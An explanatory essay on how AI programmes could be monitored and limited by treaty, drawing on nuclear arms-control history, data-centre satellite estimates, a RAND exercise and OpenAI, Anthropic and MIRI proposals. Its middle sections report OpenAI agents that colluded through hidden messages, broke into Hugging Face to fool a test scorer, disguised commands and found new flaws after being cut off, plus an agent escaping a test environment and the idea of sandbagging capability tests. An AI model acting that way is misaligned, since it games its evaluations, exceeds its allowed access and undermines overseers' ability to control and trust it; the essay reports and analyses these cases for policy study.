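Later Soviet missiles sat in concrete silos that took many months to build and never moved, so analysts could count them in photographs. They could not count the warheads inside, and missiles on trucks were much harder to track. The method still works for silos. In 2021, academic researchers used commercially available images to find about 120 new ones in the Chinese desert.

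### What satellite images show of an AI programme

Large data centres, like missile silos, are difficult to conceal. AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, notes that the massive chillers needed to remove it are hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China.

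Cottier and Bye acquired high-resolution satellite images of the campus and worked out how much heat the cooling units on each roof could remove, from their type, size and number. This gives the electrical power of the computers inside. The buildings in all three zones of the campus look nearly identical, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers and probably don't hold powerful AI chips, so the estimate excludes them. The four remaining buildings have a capacity of 286 megawatts.

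Three of the site's buildings seemed to be running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which means the fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in a public directory, puts the power in use at 170 megawatts.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the Horinger data centre, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip enters service four months after its sale. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison, and the whole site comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

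The estimate has a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000, so the top is about four times the bottom. Even 141,000 would be about 12 per cent of Colossus 2, so the method can show that one site is far behind another. It would be much less useful for comparing two rivals whose capacity differed by a fifth, which is when a government would most want to know who was ahead.

Outsiders can do all this without secret sources. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems worldwide using only public data. Governments also have better satellites and can intercept communications. American companies disclose a good deal too. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's published figure for its data centres' power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, though its estimate for Anthropic is less certain.

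A data center's cooling towers look the same whether its computers are training a new model or answering shoppers' questions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its compute without information about the customers.

### What the images leave out

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to the best American ones on reasoning tasks. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, because investors had assumed that such models required far more spending on chips. Rehman compares this shock to Sputnik as evidence that governments struggle to judge a rival's technology. The DeepSeek case reflects even worse on observers than he suggests, because the company had published the underlying model's methods and computing cost a month earlier and most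 people had not understood what they implied.

AI companies reveal more about their work than nuclear laboratories did. They publish research, lose employees to competitors and sell their models, so a rival can usually test a new model soon after its release. It is harder to learn about a model before its release. In June 2026 OpenAI began training an experimental model that was unusually persistent. The public learned about it in July, when OpenAI admitted that the model had helped to break into another company's computers.

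Self-improvement is even harder to observe because it may have no clear beginning. Each new model already helps AI researchers a little more than the last. MIRI compares the problem to "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Rehman doubts that either side's intelligence services could tell when the decisive moment had arrived, and expects people to accept only gradually that superintelligence exists, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence. People who doubted the Soviet nuclear test in 1949 had a date, a place and a sample to argue about, but there might be none of these for superintelligence.

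### Hiding an AI project

A secret nuclear programme has to hide a reactor or an enrichment plant. Syria began its reactor in 2001, and American intelligence identified it with confidence only in 2007, after obtaining photographs from inside. An AI project could finish long before such a slow search did, since Epoch AI puts the construction time of Colossus 2 at about 12 months. But a leading AI site is probably easier to find, because it uses as much power as a city, while the Syrian reactor was one plain building in a desert.

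How long an AI project could stay secret depends on whether the state has to hide the building or only what happens inside it. Suppose that each month watchers have a 5 per cent chance of finding a secret site on satellite images, a 5 per cent chance of noticing missing chips, and a 5 per cent chance of learning about the project from a defector or an intercepted message. If these chances are independent, the project has a 40 per cent chance of staying hidden for six months and a 16 per cent chance of staying hidden for a year. If the state instead trains its model in a known data centre, only a defector or an intercepted message can expose the project, and the chances rise to 74 per cent and 54 per cent. The monthly odds are guesses, though other plausible odds would also favour hiding in a known building.

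The supply of chips limits how large a secret Chinese project could be. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they would provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents, around 60 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. China also has Nvidia chips, and better training methods could make up part of the difference, but a secret project that matched the largest American one would use a conspicuously large share of the country's chips.

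The United States could hide a project more easily. If OpenAI moved a tenth of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents to a secret training run, the run would have about twice Horinger's operating capacity, and satellite images would show no change. This matters for MAIM because its usual scenario has China watching for an American breakthrough. But China's spies would have some advantages, including a freer press in the United States and American companies that compete to announce their progress.

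### Choosing a red line

MIRI's conditions for deterrence include a red line that rivals can monitor, and some candidates are much easier to monitor than others.

| Red line | What a rival could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | Huge factories that need rare equipment | Years away from any danger, and doesn't affect existing chips |
| Concentrating compute in one place | Buildings, cooling and power lines | Doesn't show what the chips are for, and owners can split them up |
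| A training run above a certain size | Very little from outside | Developers can improve a model a lot after training it |
| Dangerous results on a capability test | Nothing, unless the developer publishes them | Developers can't predict the results in advance |
| Fully automated AI research | Almost nothing without spies | May arrive gradually, and leaves little time to react |

The closer a line is to the danger, the harder it is to see a rival crossing it, which is why MIRI prefers the first two lines. Inspections agreed by treaty might make crossings of the others visible, but a state that relied on sabotage would not have those inspections.

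Compute limits also go out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, a limit of 400 megawatts would have to fall to 50 megawatts within three years to catch the same project. The lower limit would also cover many ordinary data centres, and a government that enforced it strictly would threaten a large part of its rival's economy.

Evidence that also fits innocent explanations is a poor basis for an attack. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has begun fully automated AI research, and wants to be 90 per cent sure before acting. It needs evidence that is 81 times as likely if the research has begun as if it hasn't. The radioactive dust from the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 probably met that standard, because almost nothing except a nuclear explosion produces it. A jump in a data centre's electricity use might be only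 three times as likely if the research had begun, because companies also expand to serve customers. That would raise the estimate from 10 per cent to only 25.

### Missiles, bombs and intrusions

The attack that Cold War planners feared most, a missile strike, was also the easiest to attribute. Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, and the missile's path shows where it came from. A bomb that arrived in a ship or a truck would be harder to trace. Scientists would collect the debris, measure its isotopes to work out how the fuel was made, and compare the results with what they knew about each country's material. This nuclear forensics could take days or weeks and might fail if the material came from a stock that nobody had sampled. Still, there would be few suspects, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and very few other groups could get the material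 to make one.

Far more people can break into a computer network than can launch a nuclear missile, and they can plant evidence against someone else. Hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left code that pointed to North Korea. Investigators spotted the forgery, and in 2020 the United States charged officers of Russian military intelligence. Skilled investigators often identify attackers, but it takes time, and the best evidence may come from a source that a government can't reveal, so its allies have to trust its word.

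AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers without step-by-step human instructions, also make it harder to trace an attacker from the weapon used. Nuclear material comes from a handful of producers, so its origin narrows the list of suspects. But anyone can download an open-weight AI model, one whose weights its developer has published, and use it in an attack. Investigators who identified the model would still know little about who used it.

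### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Robot Insurgency, like Two Moonshots, is a scenario in RAND's Infinite Potential series. Predd and colleagues ran it four times starting in spring 2025, with about 50 people in all, 17 of them current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and participants must advise the American president without knowing who is responsible.

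Players wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and would have moved to head off Chinese action around Taiwan. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The first response conflicts with the other two, because a government can't mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

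Some measures, which players called "no-regret" responses, made sense whoever was responsible. They included strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and drones. These steps would limit the damage, but players would still have to decide whether to mobilise.

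Players said that uncertainty about whether a second attack would follow pushed them towards more aggressive action. Suppose that wrongly mobilising against China would do 100 units of harm, and that holding back after a real Chinese attack would do 40. Mobilising is then the better choice only if the probability that China was responsible is above 71 per cent. If holding back would also invite another attack, raising its harm to 100, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The fear of a second attack therefore lowers the probability needed to justify mobilising at the time when the evidence is weakest.

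A week later in the scenario, the players learned for certain that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were taking over factories. Real investigators might still be arguing about who was responsible at that point. As in Two Moonshots, nobody played China, so the exercise can't show how well an American request for help would have worked. Its main finding doesn't depend on this, because the responses would conflict in any crisis with the same suspects.

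### An attack that nobody ordered

An incident in July 2026 resembled the second half of the scenario. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its internal network over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which model the attacker had used.

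OpenAI announced on 21 July that its unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. OpenAI could redact confidential details, and the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately on a hacking test. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to cheat and found a place on an internal server to leave each other messages. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they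 could fool it.

Neither a government nor anyone at OpenAI ordered this attack. OpenAI says the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI.

Hugging Face's investigators did not identify the attacker in their first statement. They used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, which showed them how the attack had worked but not who was behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI investigated its agents' behaviour and asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had used. Hugging Face had already revoked them because they had featured in the attack. The identification therefore depended on OpenAI's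 willingness to come forward, and it came ten days after the attack began.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Chinese investigators might have correctly traced the attack to an American company that works with the American government, but they would have misjudged its intention. The true explanation, that the agents had been trying to cheat on a test, would have sounded absurd. A government that had ordered an attack could give the same explanation, and each real accident makes that excuse more believable.

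The agents' own records might not have settled the matter. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the records it examined, an agent had made one command look like another. All of these cases were small experiments, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary that the agents were trying to mislead the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But a foreign government would have to take this account on trust, because it rests on records that the agents had tried to alter and an American company had supplied.

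### Sabotage or ordinary failure

An attacker can't be identified until the attack is noticed, and training runs are so unpredictable that an attack could easily be missed. Even obvious faults usually have causes other than an attack.

Another possible cause is the company's own AI, as OpenAI's experience shows. Its agents had been leaving messages on the internal server since May, and in early July their activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the credentials they had obtained and fixed the flaw they had used, but a few days later the agents found a different one. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A foreign intelligence service watching from outside is unlikely to be better than the company at noticing what its agents are doing.

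In the earlier example of a failed training run, officials began with a 10 per cent chance that Chinese hackers were sabotaging the company, and the failure raised it to 31 per cent. Suppose they also see a 10 per cent chance that the company's own agents are interfering, and that the agents would cause a failure as often as the hackers would. After a failure, the chance of Chinese sabotage is then 25 per cent, and the chance that something interfered with the run is 50 per cent. Signs of tampering, which would have pointed to the hackers in the earlier example, would now point equally to the agents.

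### How much accuracy a strategy requires

Nuclear intelligence went wrong in other ways besides the missile gap. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans, like that of a nuclear explosion. A White House panel thought it was probably not a nuclear explosion, while many intelligence analysts suspected an Israeli test, and the American government has never publicly settled the question. In 2002 American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the United States invaded the following year.

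These cases weaken the claim that nuclear weapons were easy to monitor and AI is uniquely hard to monitor. They also show that the consequences of a mistaken estimate depend on the policy that relies on it. The missile gap encouraged an expensive build-up, but the United States could still deter an attack without knowing exactly how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In Iraq, a mistaken estimate helped to start a war, because the policy was to prevent a programme from succeeding. MAIM is closer to the Iraqi case. A state would have to decide from an estimate whether a rival's project had become intolerable, and the rival might have nuclear weapons.

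AI may improve the estimates. It could search satellite images for data centres, as it might for missile launchers, and it helped Hugging Face detect and reconstruct the intrusion. Some obstacles can be fixed. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish the victim from an attacker and blocked the analysis. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

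AI will also help states deceive each other. Rehman notes that Russian and Ukrainian forces already use decoys that copy the appearance, radar reflection and heat of real equipment. A convincing decoy of a large data centre would be expensive because it would have to give off heat, but disguising a secret training run as ordinary commercial computing would cost almost nothing.

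## What a treaty on a dual-use technology could limit

A treaty that forbids secret training runs but allows ordinary commercial computing would be hard to enforce, because one can pass for the other. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar problem with weapons. He argued that whether two countries that both want peace can arm without frightening each other depends partly on whether they can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a country can build fortifications without seeming to plan an invasion, and the two can agree to ban the weapons that only an invader needs. Otherwise, each has to treat whatever the other buys as a threat.

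Even with ordinary weapons, governments have found it hard to distinguish offensive from defensive ones. At the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, delegates favoured limits on offensive arms but could not agree on which arms were offensive. The distinction is harder to draw for AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a hacker break in or help the owner make repairs, and nothing about the model shows how it will be used.

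### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) moved the question from offence and defence to military and civilian uses. Almost all technology is dual use, meaning it has both, so dual use alone can't explain why governments have limited missiles and warships but not anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

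When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look more closely, because a rival could make weapons in a plant that seems civilian. If the technology is also highly integrated, meaning that many other weapons and industries use it, an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating reveals too many secrets about them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

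They checked the idea against 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, such as long-range rockets since 1970. Best prospects for a treaty. | 16 cases, such as warships. Treaties are possible if inspectors see little. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Treaties are possible with intrusive inspection. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. The dead zone. |

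Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced limits on missiles.

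Three rounds of talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. By the 1980s, both armies and shipping companies relied on satellites.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about tanks or ships. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they didn't mention any wider military danger, and they saw that inspections would reassure Moscow.

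AI would be hard to limit by treaty for two reasons, according to Vaynman and Volpe's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Companies and armies can use the same model; the American military, for example, uses Claude. Inspectors would also need to see algorithms, training data and how each side uses its systems, which would expose much of that side's economy and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe object to an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on these grounds.

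The evidence for a dead zone is suggestive, consisting of five cases that Vaynman and Volpe classified themselves. In four of them no treaty emerged, and the exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no proper verification. The data also leave out technologies such as electricity that only improve other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as this kind of technology, so placing it in the dead zone is an extrapolation.

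The dead zone is also a problem only for treaties that restrict military uses and leave civilian ones alone. A limit on all AI above a certain level wouldn't require anyone to distinguish between the two. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 works this way, since it forbids peaceful nuclear explosions as well as weapons tests. Governments gave up little by accepting that ban, because few of them wanted to use nuclear explosions for projects such as digging canals, but a general limit on AI would restrict one of the world's most valuable industries.

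### A cartel that marks its weapons

Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI than limit AI itself. They find the rocket case encouraging because missiles and space rockets became distinct through deliberate choices unrelated to arms control. Armies wanted missiles that could survive an attack, and space agencies wanted rockets that could lift heavier loads. Governments could make military AI distinct by requiring it to carry a cryptographic watermark, use special chips, run on isolated networks or explain its decisions in terms that people can check.

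They think that AI development is too widespread for a single dominant state to impose such rules, and that the United States and China could not do so alone because private companies and the European Union matter too. They propose a cartel of the leading states and companies, whose members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that adopted the same marks. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, similarly requires customers to accept safeguards.

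States would gain from rules that make weapons recognisable to rivals, because such weapons deter better and are easier to limit later. Companies have accepted comparable rules for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells at a higher price. American chemical manufacturers backed the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Diamond traders benefit from the customs checks of 86 countries, which no company could organise alone. The Nuclear Suppliers Group started with commercial aims.

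A watermark identifies only the systems whose owners chose to mark them, so a state could leave it off a secret military system and run that system in a commercial data centre. Vaynman and Volpe hope that early rules would make later deception harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. In Iran's case, this depended on inspectors who could visit its plants and on uranium that left traces.

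Vaynman and Volpe also admit that the cartel would work only if the gains from cheating were small and short-lived. In particular, the first state with AGI must not be able to use it to eliminate its rivals. The cartel therefore suits a world in which AI advances gradually and leads stay narrow. It offers little in the case that worries supporters of MAIM, and it wouldn't limit how capable AI became.

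### Companies and published models

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still own all of them, but private companies would have to follow an AI treaty that governments signed. The closest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers a large private industry. Chemical companies pressed for limits on its inspections to protect their trade secrets.

Open-weight models have no close nuclear counterpart. A state can dismantle a warhead in front of witnesses, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The nearest comparison may be a leaked design. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to Libya, Iran and North Korea, but a buyer still had to build a plant and find uranium. Someone who downloads a model needs only enough chips to run it.

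A limit on open-weight models has to take effect before the models are published, and one country outside the treaty could defeat it for everyone. Every state with a capable developer therefore has close to a veto. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could function with a few holdouts because each holdout still had to obtain its own material.

### What a limit would count

A treaty that limits AI in general needs a unit that both sides can count and that tracks what they fear. SALT counted launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could see them. But a country limited to 1,000 launchers could replace 1,000 single-warhead missiles with missiles that carry three warheads each, and have 3,000 warheads without exceeding the limit. The United States put three warheads on each of its newest land-based missiles in the 1970s without breaking SALT.

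Later agreements changed how weapons were counted. SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every missile of a type tested with several warheads as though it carried several. START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules, one of which counted a bomber loaded with gravity bombs as a single warhead. Both governments knew that the totals differed from the real arsenals, but they accepted this because a few hundred extra warheads would not have let either side escape retaliation.

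AI offers several possible units, and each leaves a way to advance without breaking the limit.

| Unit | Nearest nuclear counterpart | How a developer could still advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Launchers | Run them for longer, or use better algorithms |
| Operations in a training run | Fissile material per bomb | Train more efficiently, or split the work into several runs |
| Skill at predicting text | None | Improve the model after this stage of training |
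| Results on capability tests | Explosive yield | Make a model perform badly on purpose during the tests |

A cap on chips would delay a patient developer but not stop it, because the developer could use fewer chips for longer. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At the 40 per cent rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 29,000 of these chips for 100 days, or 2,900 chips for 1,000 days.

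A threshold based on the number of operations used in training is already outdated. In 2023 an American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a level meant to cover future models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, often far fewer. They include models that advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

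SALT II counted each missile by what its type could carry. A treaty on AI could similarly count every large data centre as though it were training a new model. The parties would not need to know what the chips were doing, but a data centre that only ran existing models for customers would still count against its country's limit.

### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

In late 2026 the companies began to discuss a unit for limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that laboratories had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). On 22 November he published OpenAI's scores on a measure called perplexity, going back to GPT-3.5, and proposed the measure as a basis for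 common limits. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a shared metric for the industry.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to every possible next piece. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. Suppose a model gave the four words of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, and their geometric mean is the fourth root of that, about 0.32. Perplexity is 1 divided by the mean, or about 3.2, as if the model had been choosing among roughly three equally likely words each time. A better model that gave the same words probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 would score about 1.7. A perfect score is 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss.

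Perplexity is an appealing unit for a limit because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute. A developer that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the chips would get under a compute limit but would gain no advantage under a perplexity limit.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a general proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal would limit how far superintelligence can exceed people, and loosen those limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. It would also require developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold.

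The limits would apply even to AI that did what its makers intended. Altman and Brockman argue that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and they want every leading laboratory to commit to the same. They also want common rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause hurt it competitively.

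Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

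This is still a marked change from 2023, when OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested only that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit the growth of their training compute. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail.

The proposal is an arms-control framework that doesn't specify numerical limits. The limits are supposed to be relative to people, but the proposal measures models by perplexity, and no perplexity score corresponds to human intelligence. A model can predict text better than any person and still fail at tasks that people find easy.

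### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for completing tasks. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while its o3 had a higher, and therefore worse, loss of about 0.902 and scored 149.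 A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have allowed o3 and stopped GPT-4.5, even though o3 scored higher on the index.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's own figures also show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more useful. Pretraining has improved quickly since. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this uneven pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unused text to test on.

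Developers can also change a model's perplexity without changing its ability. If one company's software cuts the four-word passage into eight pieces instead of four, and its model gives the whole passage the same probability of 0.01, its perplexity is 1.8 instead of 3.2. Each company measures loss with its own code and text, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two curves but not their levels. A treaty would need a common test text, which everyone would have to keep out of their training data.

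Kaplan still worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Such training can teach a model to fool whatever scores it, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July. SALT's limit on launchers had a similar side effect, making extra warheads more attractive.

He prefers combining measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. These measures relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but they depend more on judgment. Two companies could honestly disagree about what share of their research AI performs, and each would have a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

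The choice of unit also determines who has to slow down. A limit on loss would restrict the company with the best pretraining most. American critics of SALT raised the same objection to limiting launchers, since Soviet missiles were larger and could carry heavier loads. Kaplan and Pachocki agree that progress should wait for better monitoring, which is more than Washington and Moscow agreed on when they began negotiating. But both speak for American companies, and no Chinese developer is part of the exchange.

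### Who would agree

The most ambitious nuclear treaty proposal came in June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, from the uranium mines onwards, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first.

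The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, according to Hatz. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND put more weight on the Soviet belief that the plan would make American dominance permanent. They conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that for a few years the shock of the bomb made powerful people take seriously ideas that would normally have sounded naive.

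The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a more successful model. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They expect no equivalent for AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability between them would look like.

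The United States and China could still share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists and smaller states. An agreement to do so would be easier to negotiate than limits on each other, but China would have to restrict the open-weight models its companies use to compete abroad. Other countries would also ask what they would get in return for staying behind.

Many strategists conclude that rivals accept limits only near parity. The missile freeze proposed in 1964 would have preserved a large American lead, and it failed. SALT succeeded after the Soviet Union had caught up. Vaynman and Volpe's explanation is that missiles became easier to recognise, but this happened over the same years, so the case can't distinguish between the two explanations. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is evidence against a strict version of the rule, because Japan accepted three-fifths of the battleship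 tonnage allowed to Britain and the United States. But Japan resented the ratio and left the system in the mid-1930s.

Whether the United States and China are near parity in AI depends on what is measured. China's largest data centres are far smaller than America's, but its models are only months behind. Beijing would therefore see a freeze on chips much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to lock in an American lead. A ceiling on capability slightly above today's best models would restrain American companies first and let Chinese ones catch up, so Washington would be reluctant to accept it. The two countries might do better to trade different things, such as an American concession on chips for Chinese restraint on releasing open-weight models. SALT was similarly uneven, allowing the Soviet Union more launchers while the United States kept more warheads.

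### Chips and fissile material

The United States has limited Chinese AI without an agreement since October 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips. Advocates of chip controls compare chips to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb, because both come from a few expensive plants and governments can track them.

AI chips have no equivalent of the minimum amount of fissile material needed for a bomb. Inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. A state with a tenth of that can't make a bomb by waiting ten times as long, but a developer with a tenth of the chips can train the same model by running them ten times as long. A company that can't import chips may also be able to rent them in another country. Vaynman and Volpe cite DeepSeek as a sign that even broad controls have not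 stopped China from competing.

Export controls can still matter a great deal in a race measured in months. Taking ten times as long to train a model is a serious handicap, and a shortage of chips also limits how many customers a company can serve and how many AI researchers it can run. But export controls slow a rival, whereas controls on fissile material can prevent it from building a bomb at all.

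Nuclear export controls also differ politically from chip controls because the superpowers imposed them together on third countries. The Soviet Union helped to found the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. American chip controls are aimed at the rival superpower, China, which therefore has a reason to build its own industry and none to help enforce the controls. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, is closer to the nuclear bargain. Its members would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits widely and deny chips only to states that refused to join.

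### The strictest proposal

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI models, but governments would prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.

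The limit on cluster size is low because a larger cluster could reach 10²⁴ operations much sooner. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years, but if the limit were 1,000 chips, an undeclared cluster could get there in a month.

The agreement would also ban research, because better methods reduce the compute that a given capability needs. If they halve it each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will fit under the limit in about seven years. If they cut it to a quarter each year, that will take less than three and a half years. Without the ban, the agreement would only delay such models, though MIRI would consider a delay of several years well worth having.

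Critics object mainly to the draft's scope. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably reject it, since they oppose any arms control for AI. Vaynman and Volpe's argument about secrets applies fully, since monitors would be present wherever either country did serious computing. Many people would also dislike the global surveillance that OpenAI's leaders warned about in 2023, although OpenAI's position has since moved somewhat towards limits. MIRI's researchers accept that the political will does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could weaken the plan.

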